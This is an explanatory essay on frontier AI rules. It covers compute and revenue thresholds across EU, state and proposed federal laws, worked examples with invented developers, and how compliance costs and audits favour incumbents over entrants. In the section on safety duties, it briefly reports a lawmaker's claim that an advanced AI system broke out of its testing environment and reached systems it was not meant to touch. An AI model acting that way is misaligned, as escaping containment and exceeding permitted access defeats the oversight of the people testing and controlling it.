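# Who gains and who loses from frontier AI rules, and whether elected bodies should decide

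## What frontier AI rules are and why they create winners and losers

Frontier AI rules are laws, executive orders and legislative proposals aimed at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to design, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Governments began writing them in 2023, and most apply to only a handful of companies. This narrow scope is deliberate, but it also leads to arguments about fairness. A rule that binds one developer but not another changes how much each must spend and how fast each can release products, and some of that cost or benefit passes on to customers and other countries.

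### Frontier models, training compute and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models partly by their danger, as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper uses "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions it recommends have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even hazardous ones like a program that searches for toxic molecules, and says more targeted law would suit those better. It also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. Statutes need a criterion officials can measure, and lawmakers mostly settled on training compute.

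A model consists largely of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that help determine its output for a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers, usually starting by having the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then correspond to the car's speed.

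The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. A common figure is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. A laptop that managed 10^12 operations per second would need about three million years to perform that many. A large data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need about eleven and a half days, and rather longer in practice because no data centre runs at its maximum.

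More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but the amount of compute doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the model is. Lawmakers find compute thresholds practical because a developer can estimate the compute before training, a regulator can check it afterwards, and universities and small companies rarely have the money to reach the threshold.

Developers also differ in how they release their models. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model through a chatbot or other service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Open release lets a small firm or university build on a model without asking permission each time, but the developer cannot recall the copies if somebody later finds a dangerous use for them.

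### Licences, thresholds and duties

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until it has been tested and the regulator has approved it. Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar licence for releasing a frontier model widely, and perhaps another for developing one. Their reason for the second is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use it internally without ever releasing it. They point out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights. But they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate.

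A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models. A company above it had to give the government information on its training plans, its protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. A threshold determines only who falls under a rule, and lawmakers can choose requirements ranging from a reporting form to a licence.

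Safety duties are obligations that apply without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, is built around them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Representative Jay Obernolte's office, 2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and model cards, which are documents describing a model. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that in the week it was introduced, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Under a reporting duty, the developer would have to disclose such an event.

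In practice, licences and duties differ mostly in when they are enforced. A developer cannot launch without a required licence, but it can launch while neglecting a duty and may face a penalty later. Delay matters more to a firm that depends on investors' money than to one already selling a profitable product, so two rules with the same safety standard can affect competitors quite differently.

### From licensing proposals to pending bills

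Licensing dominated the proposals of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper that July. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework, available from Blumenthal's office, that called for an independent body to license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it that September.

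The states legislated anyway. California enacted a lighter law on frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Connecticut added a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. Federal politicians spent much of the same period arguing about whether to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws through a task force. His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine new models before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require developers to get a license, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial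 Intelligence* (2026).

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors had earlier circulated a draft that would have preempted, or displaced, state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so any version that has not passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

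### Why the same rule costs some people more

Much of the cost of a safety audit does not depend on how many customers a company has. A large firm can spread that cost over more revenue than a small one can. This is the basic reason a uniform rule tends to burden small firms more, and drafters know it. Anderljung and colleagues, who seriously considered licensing, said its requirements should not be overly burdensome for new entrants and suggested government subsidies for smaller organisations. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised that it would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave startups alone.

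Franklin's promise is plausible because so few firms work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. But sparing startups does not settle much about competition at the frontier. The entrant that matters most to an incumbent (a firm already established at the frontier) is the one about to catch up, and it may cross the threshold at just that point.

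People who represent larger companies also cite small businesses in their arguments. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told a December 2026 panel that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He may well be right, but a national standard would also help his members, so the claim needs evidence from someone with less at stake.

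Besides company size, the effects of frontier AI rules can depend on whether a developer publishes its model weights and where it gets its computing power. Biden's order called for developers to report how they protected their weights. A closed developer could describe its security, but one that intended to publish the weights would have had no good answer, however careful it was in other respects. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train certain large models. A foreign developer with data centres at home would not appear in those reports, while one without them would have to accept the scrutiny or find computing power elsewhere.

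### Distributional effects and distributive choices

These are all distributional effects, which are changes a rule makes, intended or not, in who bears burdens or gets benefits. Nearly every rule has some. When a town lowers the speed limit outside a school, delivery drivers lose time and children gain safety. The council did not set out to harm the drivers, but it could not give them back that time without making the road more dangerous.

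Now suppose the town needs £1 million a year to maintain a bridge and decides to charge a toll. Each year 800,000 cars and 200,000 lorries cross. A charge of £1 per vehicle raises the million. So does a charge of 50p per car and £3 per lorry, if the traffic stays the same. The only difference is who pays. An engineer can work out which vehicles do more damage to the road, but the town still has to decide whether to base the toll on damage, ability to pay or equality. This is a distributive choice, meaning a decision in which several options serve the rule's purpose about equally well but favour different groups.

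Speed limits hurt some people too, so showing that a frontier AI rule hurts somebody is not enough. It also has to be asked whether another rule would have protected the public about as well while hurting somebody else instead, and experts often disagree about that. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base duties on a developer's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research, instead of on the compute used for a particular model. They believe this would track the risks better. Someone who thought the two triggers worked equally well would see the choice between them mostly as a decision about which companies carry the burden.

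### Who makes the decision

Legislatures rarely write every technical number into a statute. They can instead give an agency or other unelected body the power to make binding decisions, which is called delegation. Congress never voted on the 10^26 figure in Biden's order, which was set less directly than most such numbers. The Defense Production Act had given presidents certain powers over industry, and Biden relied on it for his reporting rule. His order then told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for coverage and keep them up to date.

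The Secretary of Commerce works for an elected president, who can overrule or dismiss him. Elected politicians have less control over an independent agency, a public body with delegated power that they cannot direct from day to day. Central banks are the best-known example. Politicians usually appoint the people who run them but do not set interest rates. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to issue the AI licences they proposed.

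They also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, because they worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers a rule or rule-maker away from the public interest and towards its own. A company might let an official expect a well-paid job later, or an agency might come to rely on the companies' engineers because it has too few of its own. A rule can help large firms without being captured. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and policy researchers. That is a good reason to read its licensing proposal with some care, but it does not show that anyone shaped the proposal to suit those companies.

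Frontier AI rules raise the questions of who gains and who loses from each kind of rule, and whether elected bodies or independent regulators should make the choices that determine this. The strongest reason for elected bodies is that when several rules would protect the public about equally well, expertise cannot settle which group should bear the burden, so the people who bear it should be able to vote out whoever made the choice. The strongest case for independent regulators is that the technology changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, and that a rich industry may find it easier to influence politicians, who need donations and want to win the next election, than specialists with secure posts.

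## How thresholds decide who carries the burden

Every frontier AI law must define which developers it applies to, and much of the burden depends on that definition. Two companies can build equally dangerous models but have quite different legal obligations because one used slightly more computation or had higher sales last year. The definitions vary considerably across the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is still a bill.

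### From a training run to a legal duty

The three state laws and the federal bill sort developers in the same order, first by whether their model is a foundation model, which learns from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, and then by training compute, with the threshold at 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model) and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. The duties apply to whoever trained the model or started training it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that a company that only hosts somebody else's model, or builds an app on it, is not a frontier developer.

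Counting the later stages of training can push a model over the threshold. Engineers often estimate the compute for a model's initial training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and that much data would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later stages take 10 to 20 percent of the total. At 15 percent, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, and the developer has duties it would otherwise have avoided.

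Revenue matters only for developers above the compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois all classify these developers as "large" if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York took this figure from California when it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois then modelled its law on both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

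The federal bill, as Obernolte introduced it, has three tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up, and the calculation is redone on the first day of each month.

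| Law | Tier | Trigger | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| | Large | Also over $500M revenue in the previous year | Published safety framework; risk assessments in the transparency report |
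| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| | Large | Also over $500M revenue in the previous year | Safety framework; risk assessments; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
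| | Large | Also over $500M revenue in the previous year | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| | Large | Also over $50M revenue and at least $1B AI spending in 36 months | Safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration and fee; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
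| | Very large | Also over $5B revenue and at least $10B AI spending in 36 months | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization |

Developers in each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. A safety framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois law starts on the same day, but large developers there have until 2028 to produce a framework and hire an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

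Under the federal bill, an auditor would check whether a large developer has followed its own framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body, would judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to correct any weakness. Even the lowest federal tier is not especially light. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, however small the company.

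The EU's approach is less mechanical. A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides it has them. Crossing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, which leaves some room for argument. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs a cutoff for choosing which models to look at.

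### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers each offer a model in the EU and in all three states. None of them has affiliates.

The giant trained its model with 10^27 operations. It earned $15 billion last year. Over the past 36 months, it earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI development.

The start-up trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over 36 months it has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion, most of it investors' money, but never more than $600 million in one calendar year.

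The laboratory found unusually efficient methods and trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It earned $700 million last year and spent $1.1 billion on AI research and development.

All three are above the EU's threshold, the laboratory by a factor of eight. So the EU presumes that each has a model with systemic risk, and they owe the same kinds of duties unless one of them successfully argues otherwise.

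In California, New York and Illinois, the giant is a large frontier developer. The start-up is over the compute line but its revenue is far below $500 million, so it publishes a basic transparency report and reports serious incidents. In New York, the transparency report includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The laboratory has no obligations under these laws, although it earned more than eleven times as much last year as the start-up did in three years.

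Under the FRONTIER Act, the giant counts as very large and needs an IVO. The start-up now counts as large, because its three-year revenue of $60 million exceeds the $50 million threshold and its spending of $1.2 billion exceeds the $1 billion threshold. It has to publish a framework, hire an auditor every year, register, pay a fee and send the government quarterly summaries of risks from its internal use of the model. If it had sold $11 million less over the three years, it would have stayed in the lowest tier. The laboratory is again exempt, because the spending and revenue tests apply only to developers that cross the 10^26 compute threshold.

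| Law | The giant | The start-up | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large tier | Large tier | Not covered |

The largest AI companies carry the heaviest duties everywhere, so their lawyers have little reason to care exactly where the thresholds are. Thresholds matter much more to start-ups and laboratories, whose duties depend almost entirely on them.

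New York's section on civil penalties sets fines only for large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The start-up must by law publish its transparency report, but that section provides no fine if it doesn't. The federal bill allows up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer and counts each further day as a new violation. If the start-up were 30 days late with a report, the maximum fine would be $30 million, which is half its revenue over three years but a tenth of one percent of the giant's. A court could impose far less.

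The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total on computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If even a tenth of the start-up's $1.2 billion, or $120 million, had gone on computing power to train frontier models, it would have owed the full set of duties. The amendment moved it down to the light tier, although its model had not changed.

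The federal bill could put the start-up back under stricter rules. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, replacing three lighter state regimes with a stricter federal one. If stricter state laws survive, as Trahan now intends, the federal duties would come on top of some of the state ones. Moving to Texas would not exempt the start-up from the state laws, which apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

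The federal bill requires a developer to meet both money tests, so it treats some companies oddly. A company that spent $12 billion on ever larger models and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. A retail conglomerate with $100 billion in revenue would also remain there if it had spent $900 million on AI and trained one model above the line. New York would put the conglomerate in its large tier and the company without sales in its lower one. A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare firms that cannot afford the duties, but it is a poor measure of danger because a lack of sales does not make a model safer.

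### What a fixed number does over time

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, as a rough proxy meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its contemporaries. No scientific finding showed that models become dangerous at that level. Such a proxy goes out of date once the models it was meant to cover have arrived.

Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm doesn't name the analysts, so the figures are best treated as rough. They also count models rather than companies, and one company can train several. Still, if the forecast is roughly right, a law that Congress or a state wrote for a handful of models would apply to dozens within a few years. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, so at least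 as many models must exceed it. According to Caputo, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already qualifies under it.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold every year while the computation needed for any given capability halves. After three years, the largest run is 64 times bigger. A model trained with 10^26 operations, once at the frontier, is now far behind it but still brings its developer under the American laws. A developer can now reach the same capability with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Any danger from that capability remains, but the new model falls below the American thresholds. During the fourth year, the computation needed falls below the EU's threshold as well.

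Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that are ordinary for their day and fewer of the capabilities that worried its drafters. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a threshold only as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

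Lawmakers can slow the drift by adding a cost test, but the effect depends on whether they join it to the computing threshold with "and" or "or". The final version of SB 1047 required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million in computing power. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then halve, a model must exceed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, even though nobody has amended the law. An Illinois bill separate from SB 315 used "or" with the same two figures. Under that wording, a model that exceeds 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap computing becomes, and a training run that costs more than $100 million is covered even if it never reaches 10^26.

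The effect of a money threshold also changes over time. Inflation and a growing AI market both raise companies' revenue, so a company with $500 million in revenue will gradually become less exceptional. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this change is slower and easier for legislators to follow than changes in training methods. That seems right in general, though a young AI company's sales can multiply within a year.

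### How models and firms stay below the line

Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which can give it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. The first version of the RAISE Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended Act's definition of a frontier model has no such clause. A firm that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of the original, but it must publish transparency reports and follow a framework only for frontier models, so the distilled model may need neither. An outsider that distils the model has no duties under the Act if it has never crossed the threshold itself.

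A model can also gain ability after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Nobody outside the company knows whether training the full o1 took more than 10^26 operations. Such models do better on many tasks when they compute for longer before answering, and that computation does not count as training. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together on one problem. Each would fall below a training threshold, however capable the group was.

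These examples are a weaker objection to the laws than they seem, because OpenAI also trains much larger models that would bring it under the same statutes. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. The serious gap is that the laws could miss a developer that relies entirely on smaller models and clever methods, like the hypothetical laboratory.

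Even an honest developer may have trouble counting the computation used to train a model. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If one model generates the practice problems for another, someone has to decide which model's total includes that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states with identical thresholds will settle such questions differently, so that the same model exceeds the threshold in one state but not in another. A company whose total comes to 9.5 × 10^25 under one method and 1.05 × 10^26 under another has an obvious reason to prefer the method that keeps it below the threshold. Regulators who suspect this would have to check the calculation before they could assess safety.

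A company could try to avoid a dollar threshold by splitting itself into several smaller companies. Legislators expected this, so the laws add up the revenue of affiliates. New York defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is under its control or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition is narrower, which looks like a drafting mistake. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it might not cover a parent that owned a developer directly. A court might well reject that reading, but adding a few words to the definition would remove the doubt.

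### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by basing coverage on the company. Their sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Under this definition, the giant and the laboratory, with its $1.1 billion, would have duties. The start-up has never spent more than $600 million in a year, so it would have none unless it planned to spend more than $1 billion this year. For the laboratory and the start-up, this reverses the result under every American law in the table.

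They argue in part that the measurement problems would go away, because a regulator would not have to decide which failed run counts or when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous new capabilities it had found, and on major decisions in between.

They also argue that some of the worst risks do not come from any particular model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other knows how to make a biological weapon. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A pill that has left the factory, by contrast, doesn't usually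 become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. So it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time but banks as whole institutions.

This second argument is more about what the duties require than what triggers them, and a law can base the two on different things. New York, for example, uses training compute to decide who is a frontier developer, but requires the large ones to describe their internal governance and their security against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of mixture as a possible intermediate step. Its weakness is that the compute test excludes a company like the laboratory before the money test applies.

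Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that defining coverage by dangerous capabilities, as the EU partly does, is difficult because researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and because these capabilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, this approach would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

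The paper considers two objections to its proposal. One is that companies would split their spending among several legal entities. The paper responds that American courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. This is fairly convincing, provided the definition of an affiliate is sound.

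The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, none of which spends anything like $1 billion. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly included findings that this could happen and that more legislation might then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that large developers would still pose distinctive risks, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. Compute thresholds have the same flaw as spending thresholds, because both rely on dangerous models being expensive to make.

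Spending is also hard to measure. If a data centre trains models at night and serves customers during the day, somebody has to split the cost between the two. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a company that had spent $990 million would cross the $1 billion line if it spent another $15 million on safety testers. Excluding those costs would be easy, but it would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

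Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on how the industry works and do not test whether spending predicts danger better than training compute does. The choice of measure makes little difference to the largest companies, since either would cover them. Until someone compares the two measures, nobody can say whether the start-up or the laboratory is more dangerous.

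## Incumbents and entrants

An audit can be a serious expense for an entrant but a minor one for an incumbent, even when both pay the same price, because much of the cost does not grow with sales. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014) points out that such costs can also increase the size a firm must reach to compete, so a rule may keep new firms out as well as burden small ones.

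### The same $20 million, divided by different things

Suppose a safety law costs the invented giant and the invented start-up $20 million a year each. Last year the giant earned $15 billion, and the start-up earned, say, $30 million of its three-year total of $60 million. If both charge $15 per million tokens, the giant sold a quadrillion tokens and the start-up two trillion, so the law costs the giant 2 cents per million tokens and the start-up $10. The start-up can hardly raise its price to $25, because its customers would leave for the giant, so its investors have to cover the cost.

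But investors pay for nearly everything the start-up does, so revenue is an odd thing to divide by. Suppose the giant spends $8 billion a year on training models and the start-up spends $400 million.

| $20 million as a share of last year's | The giant | The start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.13% | 67% |
| Training budget | 0.25% | 5% |

The start-up's burden is 500 times as heavy as the giant's when measured by revenue, and 20 times as heavy when measured by training budget. Both figures are correct, and people tend to quote whichever suits their case. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, for example, uses revenue, noting that a $2 million burden is 0.2 percent of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20 percent for a start-up with $10 million in sales.

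A bill for two-thirds of revenue would ruin a company that lives off its sales, but how long the money will last is a better measure for one that lives off capital. If the start-up has $1 billion in the bank and spends $500 million a year more than it earns, its money will last 24 months. An extra $20 million a year reduces that to about 23 months, which is a nuisance but probably won't decide whether the company survives.

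Compliance costs are not completely fixed, because a larger developer has more models to test and more staff to supervise. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites research by Trebbi and Zhang on the share of American firms' labour costs spent on regulatory tasks. This share rises with size among small firms and falls with size among large ones, so it is highest for medium-sized firms. The research covers the whole economy, but it suggests that a growing AI company could find compliance hardest just after it stops being small.

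### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

A large firm may profit from a costly rule. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed when this would happen in a market with one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small ones, which take that price and produce until another unit would cost more than it earns. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing another unit, they produce less and the market price rises. Even if the dominant firm's own costs rise too, its profits increase if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

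With the dominant firm's output held constant, the price rises by

*m* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × *f*))

where *m* is the increase in the small firms' cost per extra unit and *f* is their combined share of the market. The other two terms are elasticities. When the price changes by one percent, customers change how much they buy by *d* percent and the small firms change how much they supply by *s* percent. Suppose the small firms have 40 percent of the market, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2. A rule that costs them an extra $1 per unit then raises the price by about 44 cents. The dominant firm profits from the rule if it pays less than 44 cents per unit itself. If customers have few alternatives and *d* is only 0.4, the price rises by 67 cents and the rule is more profitable still.

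Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a possible case, because a standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They also recognise that a measure may raise demand. If independent audits persuaded hospitals and banks that AI models were safe to buy, customers might be better off even at a higher price, and small developers might gain too.

The formula does not fit a yearly audit very well, however. An audit that costs $20 million regardless of how much a firm sells does not raise the cost of producing the next million tokens, so the start-up has no reason to cut its output or raise its price. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory dealt with variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. A fixed cost helps the giant mainly if it makes a rival leave the market, stay out of it or invest less.

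This makes the gain more speculative. If the start-up's disappearance would bring the giant another $300 million in profit a year, paying $20 million is worthwhile only if the law raises the chance of that disappearance by more than about 7 percentage points. That seems unlikely if the start-up has $1 billion in the bank, but it might not be if the start-up is struggling to raise its next round of funding.

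The law may also add much less than $20 million to the giant's costs. If the giant already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and publishes a safety framework, a law requiring it to do so might cost it another $2 million, while an entrant would have to pay for everything. But an entrant can copy the parts of the giant's framework that work. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that AI companies do too little safety research partly because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. Those same spillovers make compliance cheaper for entrants.

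Some evidence suggests that the general mechanism operates outside AI. Macedoni and Weinberger, two economists who studied American lobbying reports, also found that industries where regulation intensified had more business closures, and that small firms accounted for the whole effect. They say this does not prove that regulation caused the closures. Their theory also implies that large firms, like small ones, should resist costs that rise with every unit sold, such as a tax on each cigarette. By that reasoning, an incumbent AI developer should object much more to a charge on every query than to an annual audit.

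### Waiting for a licence or an auditor

The start-up loses $500 million a year. If it had to wait nine months for permission to release a model, it would lose $375 million, almost nineteen times the yearly compliance cost. It would not waste all of that money, because its researchers could carry on with the next model. But if it needed 15 of its 24 months to train the first model and show investors that customers wanted it, the wait would use up the remaining nine.

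A large incumbent would also lose money if a new model were delayed, possibly more in dollars than an entrant would, but it could keep selling its old model and pay its staff from the proceeds. Delay also gives competitors time to catch up. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a competitor that starts nine months later can match the delayed model with about 40 percent less computation. Delay is therefore a bigger threat to an entrant than the fee for an audit, and an expensive licence that took two weeks could do less harm to competition than a cheap one that took a year.

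None of the three state laws requires a licence to release a model, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, but a shortage of auditors could still cause delays under the federal bill. The newsletter columnist amuse, writing about the bill in 2026, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The columnist writes that a developer with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better model cannot.

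The contrast is somewhat misleading. According to the column's own summary of the bill, only very large developers would need an IVO, so a shortage of IVOs would affect the incumbents first. The 12 engineers would not need even an ordinary auditor until their company reached the middle tier. A shortage would most threaten a developer like the start-up, which has just reached that tier and has no relationship with an auditor.

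Suppose three firms can each audit four developers a year. Ten developers would have no trouble finding an auditor. If the number of developers grew to 16, four would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the auditors would need four months to clear that backlog. After two years they would need eight months. The auditors would probably serve their regular customers first, leaving new ones to wait. If a large developer paid an auditor to work for nobody else, it would be making something its rivals need scarcer or more expensive, a method that Salop and Scheffman describe.

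A late audit would not by itself stop the start-up from selling its model, but it might lead to a fine and difficult questions from customers. An order to stop development would be much worse. amuse argues that investors and engineers may leave a small company before it has time to challenge such an order, and calls for early review of any decision that halts development.

The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, examine the market for assessors every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. amuse thinks this would come too late to prevent a shortage. The column proposes published waiting times, qualification standards that new assessors can meet, and a right for developers to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. These ideas are sensible, and the last would especially help a company that could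 not afford to repeat a year's work. But as the column acknowledges, if there is more competition between assessors, developers might look for a lenient one. If regulators respond with stricter qualifications, they may reduce the supply again.

### What the duties cost

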